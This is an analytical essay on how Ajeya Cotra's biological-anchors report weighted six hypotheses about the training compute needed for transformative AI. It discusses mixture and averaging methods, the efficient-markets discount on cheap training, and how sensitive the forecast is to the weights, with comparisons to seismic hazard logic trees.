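In some mixtures, the weights change with the evidence, and a model gains weight if the data were more probable under it than under the other models.

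Cotra made a rough update of this kind when she cut off the low end of the distributions for all six hypotheses, ruling out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounting those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the Lifetime distribution, about 10% of Short Horizon and less than 5% of each of the others. She counted this loss against each hypothesis when she chose its weight. In the example with two hypotheses, multiplying the Lifetime weight by 0.7 and rescaling would lower it from 50% to about 41%.

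The method assumes that the true model is on the list. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) describes it as "soft model selection". The forecaster averages only while it is unclear which model is right, and with enough data nearly all the weight goes to one of them. If none of the models is true, the weight goes to whichever is closest to the truth, even if a blend of several would predict better (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017, *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*). Suppose forecasters could measure the requirements of many comparable systems, and the values clustered around 10³³ FLOP. With the two narrow distributions from the example, the method would give Lifetime nearly all the weight, although its median was 5 OOM too low.

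Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best at predicting observations not used to fit the models. Stacking requires a record of outcomes, but no transformative training run had happened by 2020, so Cotra had to set her weights by judgement.

The assumption of a true model may matter less than it seems, though. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes the statistician George, who held that averaging can improve predictions even if every model is wrong, because blends of the models can come closer to the truth than any one of them. A forecaster who wants a sensible probability for each amount of computation can accept the contradiction that some statisticians see in giving a prior probability to a model known to be false. Wide, overlapping distributions cover requirements that none of the six hypotheses explains, so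 the overlap is an advantage here.

The width of a distribution also affects how evidence changes its weight. Yao and colleagues consider a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. If a modeller gives it a prior with a scale of 100 instead of 10, the estimate of the parameter barely changes, but the model's probability falls by a factor of about ten. Similarly, a narrower Lifetime curve with the same median would have lost less in Cotra's update. The weights and widths are therefore not independent choices, even though her spreadsheet lets a user change the weights alone.

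### When all the anchors are rough guesses

Many readers understand the anchors differently. In a 2026 retrospective posted on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes them as intuitively compelling guesses that Cotra "turned … into a weighted average". He suggests that the highest and lowest cancel out and leave something close to the most plausible guess. On this view, the anchors are crude measurements of one quantity, and a forecaster combines them because some may be too high and others too low.

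If so, the disagreement between the anchors is mostly noise, and a forecaster should remove it. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of combining epidemic forecasts that correspond to the two views. The linear opinion pool, the usual name for a mixture of forecasts, keeps the disagreement, while the Vincent average removes it by averaging the forecasts at each percentile. For example, the 10th percentile of the combined forecast is the average of the individual forecasts' 10th percentiles.

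For the two narrow anchors, the Vincent average is a bell curve centred on 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The logarithmic pool gives the same curve here because the two anchors are equally wide. The mixture has the same average exponent, 34.5, but more than six times the spread, so it leaves a large probability that TAI needs very little computation or an enormous amount. Someone who looks only at the central estimate could therefore overlook the difference between treating the anchors as rival claims and treating them as rough guesses.

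Howerton and colleagues tested the linear pool and the Vincent average on simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. They used four models that assumed different transmission rates. In one set of tests, the models also differed on whether immunity fades, which would let the disease persist and reinfect people. They then generated outcomes under ten possible sets of true conditions and scored the combined forecasts of total cases. The linear pool scored better for 84% of the outcomes. It kept a peak at 1,500 to 2,000 cases, where outbreaks with fading immunity ended up. The Vincent average moved that peak to between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, where few outbreaks ended up, whether or not immunity faded.

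Fading immunity made little difference to the number of cases in the worst week, because that week came during the first wave. The models therefore differed mainly in their rates of transmission, and the Vincent average did better for 54% of the outcomes. That rose to 71% when the true rate was the average of the four models' rates, which made their differences errors around a common value.

Their advice is for cases where nobody can check the combined forecast in time, which certainly include TAI. A forecaster should use a linear pool to keep the disagreement if it reflects different ways the world might be, and a Vincent average to smooth it out if it resembles sampling error. Using a linear pool on something like sampling error exaggerates extreme outcomes, while using a Vincent average on different ways the world might be hides them.

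By this standard, the case for averaging the anchors is weak. If two independent measurements of one quantity each had a standard deviation of 1 OOM, a gap of 13 OOM between them would be more than nine standard deviations of the difference, too large to plausibly be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 5 OOM each, the gap is only 1.8 standard deviations, so its size alone does not rule out that the anchors are rough guesses at one quantity. But averaging cancels errors only if they are at least partly independent, and the six estimates share assumptions about the brain.

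The Lifetime and Evolution hypotheses look more like a floor and a ceiling than noisy estimates of the same quantity, and Cotra gave each a long tail toward the other. If the true value lies between them, a mixture with two narrow peaks would put the probability in the wrong places, while an average would imply unjustified precision about where between them the value lies. Her long tails are a reasonable way to avoid both mistakes.

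A mixture also suits Short, Medium and Long Horizon, even though they are three ranges of a single parameter, horizon length. The parameter might be a minute or a year, and a mixture keeps both possibilities open, which fits what Cotra knew about it. Averaging values from the three distributions would leave only the middle of the range. That would make sense if they were repeated measurements with random error, but nobody has made such measurements of horizon length.

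### Whether a mixture is too wide

A well-known result in statistics seems to count against mixtures. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

Averaging forecasts does not add up the evidence behind them. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two calibrated forecasters both give an 80% chance of rain. Each has seen evidence that favours rain by four to one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they favour rain by sixteen to one, which makes the probability of rain 94%, while the average of the forecasts is still 80%.

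*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to forecasts of a quantity and showed that the combined forecast, a linear pool, is too spread out. The proof uses the percentile of each forecast at which the actual outcome falls. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles are evenly spread from 0 to 100 over many forecasts. The outcome's percentile in the linear pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the separate forecasts. Because those percentiles are not perfectly correlated, their average varies less than they do, and outcomes fall near the middle of the pool too often.

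The theorem does not show that Cotra's distribution is too wide, because it concerns forecasters who are each calibrated about the same outcomes. Each anchor is meant to be calibrated only if its own hypothesis is right. The Lifetime distribution describes what to expect if the Lifetime hypothesis is right, and in the narrow example it would be badly wrong if Evolution were right. By the law of total probability, the mixture has the right spread if the weights are sound and each distribution is sound under its own hypothesis.

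The theorem is more relevant if the anchors are rough guesses based on different evidence, since each is then a separate forecast of the requirement. But it also assumes that the individual forecasts are already wide enough. Gneiting and Ranjan note that in practice forecasts are often too narrow, so the extra spread from pooling helps. They think this partly explains why linear pools have done so well. Cotra's distributions for the requirement are already very wide, so she may have needed the extra spread less than most forecasters.

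## How the original weights were chosen

Cotra set the weights of the six hypotheses by judgement and wrote out her reasons. She started with the hypotheses that require the most computation. She gave a 90% probability that the computation of the Evolution hypothesis, or less, would be enough to train TAI with the methods of 2020, and an 80% probability for Long Horizon or less. She then judged the other four hypotheses one at a time and got the remaining weights by subtraction.

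| Hypothesis | Weight | This hypothesis or a cheaper one | Where the weight comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | Direct judgement |
| Short Horizon | 20% | 25% | Direct judgement |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | Direct judgement |
| Medium Horizon | 30% | 65% | Direct judgement |
| Long Horizon | 15% | 80% | 80% − 65% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% | 90% − 80% |
| None of the six | 10% | – | 100% − 90% |

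Cumulative questions are easier to answer than questions about single hypotheses because a forecaster can judge whether some amount of computation would be enough without choosing between rival explanations. The probability must also rise with the amount, so inconsistencies are easy to spot. But Cotra asked the cumulative question at only two thresholds. The 65% in the table is the sum of four separate judgements, and Long Horizon was assigned what was left. If she had given Medium Horizon 35%, Long Horizon would have dropped to 10% without any new evidence about long horizons.

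### The two thresholds

Cotra's 90% rests partly on the wastefulness of natural selection, in which populations were larger than necessary and some organisms survived by luck. Machine learning had also used far less computation than evolution to make substantial progress on abilities that natural selection strongly favoured in animals, such as recognising objects and controlling movement. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would use 18 OOM more computation than DeepMind used for AlphaStar, enough to train a model more than 8 OOM larger than those of 2020 on far more data than existing trends suggest it would need. Cotra doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail, because most had never considered one. Even someone very pessimistic about machine learning could accept her 90%, since a run of that size was so far out of reach.

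She thought an unassigned weight of 25% was also defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. The point about experts is only a good reason not to be confident of failure, so most of the support for 90% has to come from the progress on evolved abilities. Many animals share those abilities, whereas TAI would need some that only humans have shown.

The 80% depends on how one views the Long Horizon hypothesis, which Cotra treated as a default that errs toward overestimating the compute required. It assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, an ordinary network design, data needs that grow almost in proportion to model size, and no shortcut around long training tasks. She saw two ways that even this much compute could be insufficient. Gradient descent might be unable to find a transformative model at all, for instance because it always gets stuck in one of a vast number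 of bad solutions. Or the hypothesis's numbers might be too low, perhaps because the brain is much more powerful than she estimated.

She had no strong reason to believe either. Gradient descent had already produced many useful behaviours, including language modelling, which many transformative tasks would require. It was unclear whether the models of 2020 could learn new skills quickly, but she thought they might be too small. By her framework they should have been much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee, and she saw nothing in their performance that obviously contradicted this. This match with her framework is weaker support than the successes, because somebody who thought gradient descent would never produce a fast learner would have predicted the same failures.

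Cotra could see how someone might assign one third instead of 80% at this threshold, though not much less. With 10% still unassigned, that would raise the Evolution hypothesis's weight from 10% to about 57%. The weights on hypotheses requiring less compute would have to shrink, since the four she judged directly already add up to 65%. She acknowledged that dividing up the 90% was more debatable than arriving at it, and depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

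### The four direct judgements

Each of the cheaper hypotheses rejects at least one of the Long Horizon assumptions, so Cotra asked how plausible each rejection was.

Cotra gave Medium Horizon the most weight, 30%. If learning to learn would naturally take a horizon of several months, or about 10⁷ seconds, a reduction of 2 to 3 OOM would shorten it to between three hours and a day. She found it highly plausible that some combination of early rewards, shorter steps and skills carried over from short tasks would achieve this. Reaching the Short Horizon range would require a reduction of 5 or 6 OOM. She also expected a model trained on tasks of hours or days to do much more valuable work than one trained on tasks of seconds or minutes.

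She gave Short Horizon 20% because she saw a substantial chance that the same methods would work that well. Several researchers had told her it was plausible that learning to predict what happens next would account for most of the training compute. This is the only one of the six weights for which she cites other people's opinions.

The Genome hypothesis's 10% weight, twice that of Lifetime, is harder to reconcile with Cotra's reasons. She was sceptical of both readings of the hypothesis. She kept it because she found the looser one, about the share of long-horizon training, "somewhat plausible", though she did not strongly prefer it to other ways of estimating the same thing. The extra weight goes to a region that the horizon hypotheses already cover, since the Genome median is only one order of magnitude below the Medium Horizon median.

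She gave the Lifetime hypothesis a weight of 5% for two reasons. Companies would already have trained a transformative model if it took so little computation, and AI models consistently need many more examples than people do to learn a similar skill. She had already used the second reason when she set the Lifetime median 3 OOM above the computation in a human lifetime. After that shift, the hypothesis implies that models will learn much less efficiently than people, so their inefficiency should count less against it. It should still count somewhat, because AlphaStar played for 10,000 human lifetimes without coming close to being transformative, and 3 OOM allows for only 1,000.

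### The discount on cheap training

When Cotra cut off the low end of the distributions, before choosing the weights, she made the discount total below 10²³ FLOP and let it shrink to nothing at 10²⁷. Between those points she interpolated on a logarithmic scale. If k(x) is the share of the original probability that survives at x FLOP, the natural reading of her rule is

**k(x) = (log₁₀ x − 23) / 4, for x between 10²³ and 10²⁷**

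At 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the rule works out as follows:

| Requirement | Cost of the computation in 2020 | Share of the probability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $1 million | 0% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $10 million | 25% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $100 million | 50% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 billion | 75% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $10 billion | 100% |

The next step rescales each distribution so that it adds up to 1 again. The new density is pᵢ(x)k(x)/Sᵢ, where pᵢ(x) is the original density and Sᵢ is the total share of hypothesis i that survived, about 0.7 for Lifetime and 0.9 for Short Horizon.

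Renormalising hides the loss. On Cotra's chart the Lifetime curve actually becomes taller after the cut, because the same total area covers a narrower range. The loss therefore has to show up in the weight, which Bayes' rule rescales by the surviving share:

**new wᵢ = wᵢSᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ**

The sum includes the unassigned weight, which is not reduced. The evidence rules out some of the amounts that the hypothesis allows and also makes the hypothesis as a whole less credible, so changing both the curve and the weight is not double counting.

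Cotra did not publish the weights she had in mind before this step, but we can estimate them by dividing each final weight by its surviving share and rescaling. By this estimate, the cut lowered the Lifetime weight from about 6.8% to 5%. The calculation treats hypotheses that lost less than 5% as having lost nothing.

She describes an update of almost a factor of 2 to the Lifetime weight, but losing 30% of the distribution would reduce its weight by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, before rescaling. A factor of 2 would fit a cut that removed everything below 10²⁷ FLOP, the Lifetime median before the discount. If she did halve the weight, she must have started at about 9%, and the cut she describes would justify a fall only to about 7%. If this was a slip, it lowered the weight on the Lifetime hypothesis by 2 percentage points.

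There was no matching cut at the high end. Cotra explained to Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, that evidence about affordable training affects only a few orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to remove those from within each hypothesis. She had no specific reason to remove any at the top, but she thought the high-compute hypotheses fitted the overall evidence less well, so she gave them lower weights.

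### The efficient-markets argument

Cotra calls the reasoning behind the discount an "efficient markets" argument, after the hypothesis that prices already reflect what investors can know. It has five premises:

1. A transformative model would be worth enormously more than it cost to train.
2. Many companies in 2020 could have paid far more than the roughly $1 million that AlphaStar cost.
3. If a training run within their means could have produced such a model, at least one company would have had reason to expect it.
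4. A company that expected it would have gone ahead, and would have succeeded by 2020.
5. No company had trained a transformative model, or even one with a massive economic impact.

The required run was therefore probably too expensive for these companies. Premises 2 and 4 weaken as the cost rises, so the discount does too. Many companies would risk $10 million on a promising project, but few could risk $10 billion on something nobody had ever done.

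The first two premises and the last are hard to dispute. Premise 3 assumes that companies could tell in advance what a much larger run would achieve, but a company that underestimates the value of scale can leave a profitable run untried for years. Premise 4 has a timing problem, because Cotra defines the requirement as the computation that would be enough if researchers had two to five years to work on the design. If TAI had needed 10²⁵ FLOP and three years of such work starting in 2020, nobody would have trained it by the time she wrote. Its absence counts as evidence only if companies would have started the work well before 2020.

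Her broader version of the argument partly avoids this, because investors can react to a model that nobody has trained yet. If TAI was only a few years and a few hundred million dollars away, the market had greatly underpriced AI companies and the chips and researchers they needed. Cotra also argued that technologies usually advance more gradually than the Lifetime hypothesis implies. Under that hypothesis, the value AI adds to the economy each year could jump very quickly from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, with no intermediate stage. She would have expected AI to be much more valuable already if the hypothesis were right, though she did not believe that markets are always efficient or that progress is always continuous.

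Kokotajlo agreed that this evidence counted against cheap training, but thought Cotra had made too much of it. He pointed to evidence on the other side: deep learning had been surprisingly successful, large companies were investing heavily in AI by historical standards, and some experts thought they were close to building human-level systems. He thought these considerations mostly cancelled the discount. If companies' behaviour reveals what they expect, as the original argument assumed, then their growing investment matters as well as the training runs they had not attempted.

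But the discount explains only a small part of why the Lifetime weight is low. Removing the discount would raise the weight from 5% to about 7%, or to about 9% if Cotra really did halve the weight. Anyone who wants a much higher weight must think the hypothesis was more plausible before the discount.

Kokotajlo gives a reason for thinking so in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argues that evolution typically makes things complex and efficient even where a simple, wasteful design would do almost as well for human purposes. In his view, the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are therefore almost no evidence that TAI will be hard to build, although people often cite them to argue that it must be far off. If he is right, engineers could match the brain's abilities without matching its efficiency. But a wasteful design uses more computation, and his argument does not establish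 whether it would use 1,000 times more, as the Lifetime median assumed before the discount, or a billion times more. He claims to provide only weak evidence that a human brain and a human lifetime make a reasonable anchor.

Cotra's distribution also puts little probability on low compute requirements compared with a crude benchmark. Spreading 90% evenly over the 18 orders of magnitude from 10²³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP gives each 5%, so requirements below 10²⁸ get 25%. Cotra's mixture gives them less than 10%, as shown by her affordability curve, which reaches 10% only in about 2031, when, on her trends, a developer could already buy more than 10²⁸ FLOP. An even spread assumes no evidence about which requirements are more likely, but Cotra had some. Existing models needed a great deal of data, which is a fair reason to put less probability at the bottom of the range. How much less is a matter of judgement,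 and 5% for Lifetime seems low but not unreasonable.

### The unassigned 10%

If all six hypotheses underestimate the computation TAI requires, the framework gives no estimate of how much more is needed. For the calculation, Cotra assumes that nobody will develop TAI this century if the requirement with 2020 methods exceeds the Evolution range. She calls this assumption somewhat conservative. If the unassigned weight stays at 10%, the cumulative probability of TAI cannot exceed 90%, however cheap computing becomes.

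The assumption is reasonable given her other inputs. By 2100 the largest economy would be about ten times its 2020 size, so 1% of its output would be roughly $2 trillion. At her ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, that buys about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. The median requirement under the Evolution hypothesis would have fallen to 10³⁶ FLOP by then, so a developer could only just afford it. A requirement far above the Evolution range would still be unaffordable.

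The exception is a research breakthrough. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra distinguishes steady improvements in algorithms from advances that turn an "impossible" training problem into a "broadly feasible" one. Such an advance could bring TAI within reach even if all six hypotheses had been wrong about 2020. The unassigned weight also covers the case where gradient descent cannot find a transformative model at all. Developers would then need a new method, and its arrival has little to do with the price of computing.

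### One person's judgement

Cotra chose all these weights herself. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were her technical advisors, but she wrote that the conclusions were her own and that readers should not take them as representative of either man's views. She did not poll experts, so her ranges of 10% to 25% and one third to 80% show only how much disagreement she considered reasonable, not how much informed people disagreed.

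Anyone reviewing the weights also could not check them against results, and Cotra had no record of similar judgements about other technologies that would show whether outcomes she considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten judged that the weighted average was close to a plausible value but found it hard to tell whether the method had worked or Cotra had been lucky.

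The weights are also coarse. All seven are multiples of 5%, which is about as fine a distinction as anyone could make on such evidence. A change of 5 percentage points is modest for Medium Horizon, but it would either double the weight on Lifetime or remove that hypothesis altogether.

When Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her estimates as "very much in flux" and said she had concentrated on the structure of the framework. She had also worked with Ought, which made the forecasting platform Elicit, to let readers see other people's forecasts for various inputs. Because her reasons were public, readers could say where they disagreed. One commenter on the announcement called the report the best thing ever written about AI timelines, but argued that its distribution for the compute requirement should be shifted substantially toward lower values.

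Publishing reasons does not always make a disagreement easy to resolve, though. In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA: Ajeya Cotra, researcher at Open Phil* (2021), Cotra said that somebody who builds a better model of one part of the problem can often persuade others to adopt it, although they may then adjust another rough input to preserve an intuition that matters to them. Disagreements over the anchor hypotheses are harder to resolve, because much of the reasoning happens in what she called "hard-to-access mental alchemy". A critic can reframe the question, or trace the disagreement back to a deeper one and argue about that. This kind of criticism can be applied to the timing problem in the efficient-markets argument, but mostly not to the choice of 30% instead of 20% for Medium Horizon, because her reasons are compatible with either number.

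## How the weights shape the forecast

One can test how much a choice of weight matters, such as 30% or 20% for Medium Horizon, by changing the weights in a simplified version of Cotra's mixture. A new set of weights can change the middle of the distribution, its overall spread or its tails, but it doesn't always change all three.

### A simplified mixture

The simplified version keeps Cotra's six weights and her six medians, which run from 28 for Lifetime to 41 for Evolution on a logarithmic scale. It differs from her model in three ways:

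- Each hypothesis is a symmetrical bell curve on the logarithmic scale, without the long tails of her Lifetime and Evolution curves.
- All six curves have the same standard deviation.
- The curves keep a little probability below 10²³ FLOP, which she ruled out.

Cotra gives no standard deviation for her finished curves, but one can estimate it for the neural network hypotheses. She allowed about 3 OOM of uncertainty on either side for model size. If 3 OOM is two standard deviations, model size has a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. Training compute grows as the 1.8th power of model size, so its standard deviation from this source is 2.7 OOM. Horizon length is spread evenly over 3 OOM within each hypothesis, which adds a standard deviation of 0.9 OOM. The combined standard deviation is √(2.7² + 0.9²), or about 2.8 OOM. The Lifetime and Evolution curves are wider, since she built a spread of about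 5 OOM into each. The calculations below use a standard deviation of 3 OOM unless otherwise noted.

With that value, the cumulative probability reaches 10% at 10²⁹·⁰ FLOP and 50% at 10³⁵·⁰ FLOP. Cotra's own curve reaches these percentages in 2031 and 2052. Extending her trends without the gradual flattening gives effective compute of about 10²⁹·³ FLOP in 2031 (at the Short Horizon rate of algorithmic progress) and 10³⁵·⁶ in 2052 (at the Medium Horizon rate). The simplified mixture is therefore close enough to hers for comparing sets of weights, but too crude for predicting dates.

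### Where the spread comes from

Leave aside the unassigned 10% for now and rescale the six weights to add up to 1. The mean of the mixture is then 34.6. Its variance again has one part within the hypotheses and one between them:

**variance = σ² + Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − 34.6)² = σ² + 11.9**

The second term corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOM between the hypotheses. Its share of the total depends on σ, the standard deviation within each hypothesis:

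| Standard deviation within each hypothesis | Standard deviation of the mixture | Share of variance within hypotheses | Share between hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM | 4.0 OOM | 25% | 75% |
| 3 OOM | 4.6 OOM | 43% | 57% |
| 5 OOM | 6.1 OOM | 68% | 32% |

Disagreement between hypotheses and uncertainty about model size and the other parameters contribute equally to the spread when σ is about 3.5 OOM. With wider curves, most of the spread comes from the parameters. Cotra's neural network curves seem to be a little narrower than 3.5 OOM and the Lifetime and Evolution curves wider, so neither source clearly dominates.

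The split of variance between and within hypotheses also depends on how Cotra drew the categories. If she had used one wide distribution for horizon length instead of three hypotheses, some of the variance between hypotheses would have counted as variance within a single hypothesis.

Evolution accounts for 39% of the variance between hypotheses and Lifetime for 20%, although together they have only a sixth of the rescaled weight. Genome and Medium Horizon have 44% of the weight but contribute about 1% of the variance, because both lie near the mean.

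Much of the variance therefore comes from requirements too high to affect the first half of the forecast. If a forecaster drops the Evolution hypothesis and adds its 10% to the unassigned weight, the variance between the remaining hypotheses falls from 11.9 to 7.6, but the overall median rises by only 0.03 OOM. Developers would reach the other hypotheses' requirements long before 10⁴¹ FLOP, so most of the curve barely changes whether TAI needs that much compute or is out of reach altogether. The Evolution weight mainly affects the probability late in the century.

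### What other weights would change

The variance split only describes what the spread consists of, so one has to recalculate the distribution to see the effect of changing the weights. The table shows the results for several sets of weights, each with 10% unassigned and a standard deviation of 3 OOM within each hypothesis. Apart from the standard deviations, the numbers are exponents, so 35.0 means 10³⁵·⁰ FLOP.

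| Weights | Standard deviation of the six (OOM) | 10% point | Median | 75% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 4.6 | 29.0 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| 15% on each hypothesis | 5.2 | 27.8 | 35.0 | 39.8 |
| All 90% on Medium Horizon | 3.0 | 30.8 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| 20 points from Medium Horizon, half to Lifetime and half to Evolution | 5.5 | 27.7 | 35.3 | 40.4 |
| All 15 points from Long Horizon to Short Horizon | 4.4 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
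| One third on Long Horizon or cheaper, the rest on Evolution | 4.9 | 31.6 | 39.7 | 42.9 |

Equal weights give the same median as Cotra's weights, because the medians of the six hypotheses she chose lie fairly evenly around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP. Her weights did change the early tail, raising the 10% point by 1.2 orders of magnitude, mostly because she gave the Lifetime hypothesis 5% instead of 15%.

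Astral Codex Ten claims that the model's estimates barely change without the anchors other than Medium Horizon. In the row with only that anchor, this is true of the median, which moves by 0.1 OOM. But the 10% point rises by 1.8 OOM, and the probability that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough falls from 14% to 6%. Astral Codex Ten also faults the model for giving less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast, and dropping the hypotheses that require less compute would have lowered that chance further.

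Moving weight from Medium Horizon to both ends also leaves the median almost unchanged. The Lifetime and Evolution medians average 34.5, the same as Medium Horizon's, so the mean does not change. But the 10% point falls by 1.3 OOM, and the chance that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough rises to 21%. A planner preparing for very early TAI would therefore need to look at more than the median.

Moving weight from Long to Short Horizon is different because all of it goes in one direction. The median falls by 1.4 OOM, a factor of about 25, and the 10% point falls by 0.8 OOM. The width of the curves hardly changes this result. Raising σ from 2 to 5 cuts the share of variance between hypotheses from 75% to 32%, but the fall in the median only shrinks from 1.4 to 1.3 OOM. The mean falls by 1.2 OOM at any width, since 15 of the 90 points of weight move down by 7 OOM.

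For small changes there is a simple approximation. If a forecaster moves a weight ε from hypothesis j to hypothesis i, then

**shift in median ≈ −ε × [Fᵢ(m) − Fⱼ(m)] / f(m)**

Here m is the current median of the whole distribution, Fᵢ(m) is the probability under hypothesis i that the requirement is no higher than m, and f(m) is the density of the mixture at m. With Cotra's weights, f(m) is 7.6 percentage points per OOM, and the values of F are:

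| Hypothesis | Probability that the requirement is at most 10³⁵·⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 99% |
| Short Horizon | 91% |
| Genome | 70% |
| Medium Horizon | 57% |
| Long Horizon | 16% |
| Evolution | 2% |

When weight moves from one hypothesis to another, the shift in the median depends on the difference between the percentages of the two curves that lie below the median. Moving 5 points from Short Horizon to Lifetime lowers the median by only 0.05 OOM, because nearly all of both curves lies below it. Taking the 5 points from Medium Horizon instead lowers it by about 0.3 OOM. Doubling the much-debated Lifetime weight therefore affects the median much less than the early tail.

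If Cotra had given Medium Horizon 20% instead of 30%, her method of subtraction would have moved the other 10 points to Long Horizon. By the same formula, the median would then have risen by slightly more than half an OOM. That is small compared with the 13 OOM between the Lifetime and Evolution medians, so she could reasonably have chosen between the two weights by intuition.

The last row in the table of weights makes a much bigger change. It cuts the combined weight on Long Horizon and the hypotheses that need less compute from Cotra's 80% to one third, and scales down all five in proportion. This raises the median by 4.7 OOM, even though Cotra could imagine someone choosing that one third. The median can therefore move a long way when someone has a reason to favour one end of the range, although it is stable when changes to the weights balance around the middle.

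### Rival models of earthquakes

Earthquake engineers also weight competing models, and they have measured how the weights affect their results. To estimate how strongly the ground may shake at a site, they need an equation that predicts shaking from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. Researchers have published many such equations, and most regions have too few recordings to show which is best. Engineers therefore use a "logic tree", in which each equation has a branch and a weight reflecting their confidence in it.

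Cotton, Scherbaum and colleagues (2006) write in *Criteria for Selecting and Adjusting Ground-Motion Models for Specific Target Regions* that the weights in a logic tree matter less as it gets more models, and can matter considerably less than the choice of models. This view rests partly on the work of Sabetta, Lucantoni and colleagues (2005), who concluded in *Sensitivity of PSHA results to ground motion prediction relations and logic-tree weights* that with four or more equations, the weights do not significantly affect the hazard estimated in a probabilistic seismic hazard assessment (PSHA).

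Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues (2012), in *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe*, tested how much the choice of weights affects a hazard estimate. For regions with active, shallow faults, they chose four equations that predict ground shaking and compared seven sets of weights. One equation had a weight of 10% in one set and 40% in another. On hazard maps for imaginary earthquake sources, switching from their preferred weights to any of the alternatives changed the results by an average of no more than 15% across a map. The equations disagreed more, with two of the four predicting shaking about 30% stronger than the others for one type of source and about 60% stronger for another.

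In subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides under another, changing the weights moved the hazard by only 4% to 10%, even though two of the four equations predicted shaking roughly six times as strong as the other two did. This small effect reflects both how a logic tree works and how little the two sets of weights differed. The equations that predicted stronger shaking had 60% of the weight in one set and 50% in the other. Moving all the weight from one pair of equations to the other could have changed the estimate by about a factor of six.

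The same is true of Cotra's model. Equal weights and her own give the same median because both are balanced around the middle, but shifting weight to one side moves the median a long way. Having more than four models doesn't prevent this when they disagree by many orders of magnitude (OOM). A factor of six is only 0.8 OOM, while the Short and Long Horizon medians are 7 OOM apart.

Choosing which models to include is also a form of weighting, since leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero. If Cotra had considered only the four hypotheses that require the least compute and weighted them equally, the mean would have been 10³¹·⁸ FLOP. With only the four that require the most, it would have been 10³⁶·⁸ FLOP, a difference of five orders of magnitude. Most changes to the weights on a fixed list would shift the mean much less.

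*Uncertainty analysis for seismic hazard in Northern and Central Italy*, another earthquake study, more directly compares the effects of rival models and uncertain parameters. It used a logic tree with alternative shaking equations and alternative values for the largest possible earthquake and the ratio of small earthquakes to large ones. The choice of equation, which is a choice between models, contributed most to the variation in the results. Whether models or parameters matter more depends on how far apart the models are and how well the parameters are known. Cotra's shared parameters were much less certain than her fixed growth rates imply.

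Cotton and colleagues also point out that nobody can be sure a list of models is exhaustive. The weights may therefore not count as probabilities, which must cover every possibility. Engineers usually give all the weight to the models on their list, but Cotra left some unassigned.

### The weight on none of the six

The unassigned weight adds nothing to the probability of TAI this century, so the other six hypotheses have to supply all of it. If the unassigned weight is u, the overall probability reaches 50% when the mixture of the six reaches

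**50% / (1 − u)**

With 10% unassigned, the overall median is therefore the 56th percentile of the six-part mixture. With 25%, it is the 67th. The table uses the simplified mixture and keeps the relative weights of the six hypotheses the same:

| Unassigned weight | Percentile of the six-part mixture | 10% point | Median | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50th | 28.8 | 34.4 | 100% |
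| 10% | 56th | 29.0 | 35.0 | 90% |
| 25% | 67th | 29.5 | 36.4 | 75% |

Raising the unassigned weight from 10% to 25% shifts the median by 1.4 orders of magnitude, about as much as moving all the Long Horizon weight to Short Horizon, but shifts the 10th percentile by only half an order of magnitude. The effect is larger at higher percentiles because the rest of the distribution must reach the same total probability with less weight.

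Multiplying Cotra's whole curve by 75/90 applies the same change to her own results, without any simplification. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 visual summary of her report, lists the original probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. With 25% unassigned, they would be about 7%, 39% and 65%. The reduction grows from about 1 percentage point for 2030 to 13 for 2100.

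If the unassigned weight were 50%, a value Cotra could not see anyone defending, the forecast probability of TAI would approach 50% but never exceed it. With a higher weight, the forecast would have no median date. Someone who doubts the whole approach might say that TAI will not come from scaling up 2020 methods, and the model would represent that doubt as a large unassigned weight.

### How orders of magnitude become years

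If effective compute grows by g OOM a year, changing the compute requirement by d OOM moves the forecast date by d/g years. This assumes that g is constant and the same for every hypothesis, but in Cotra's model growth slows down, and algorithms improve at different rates under different hypotheses.

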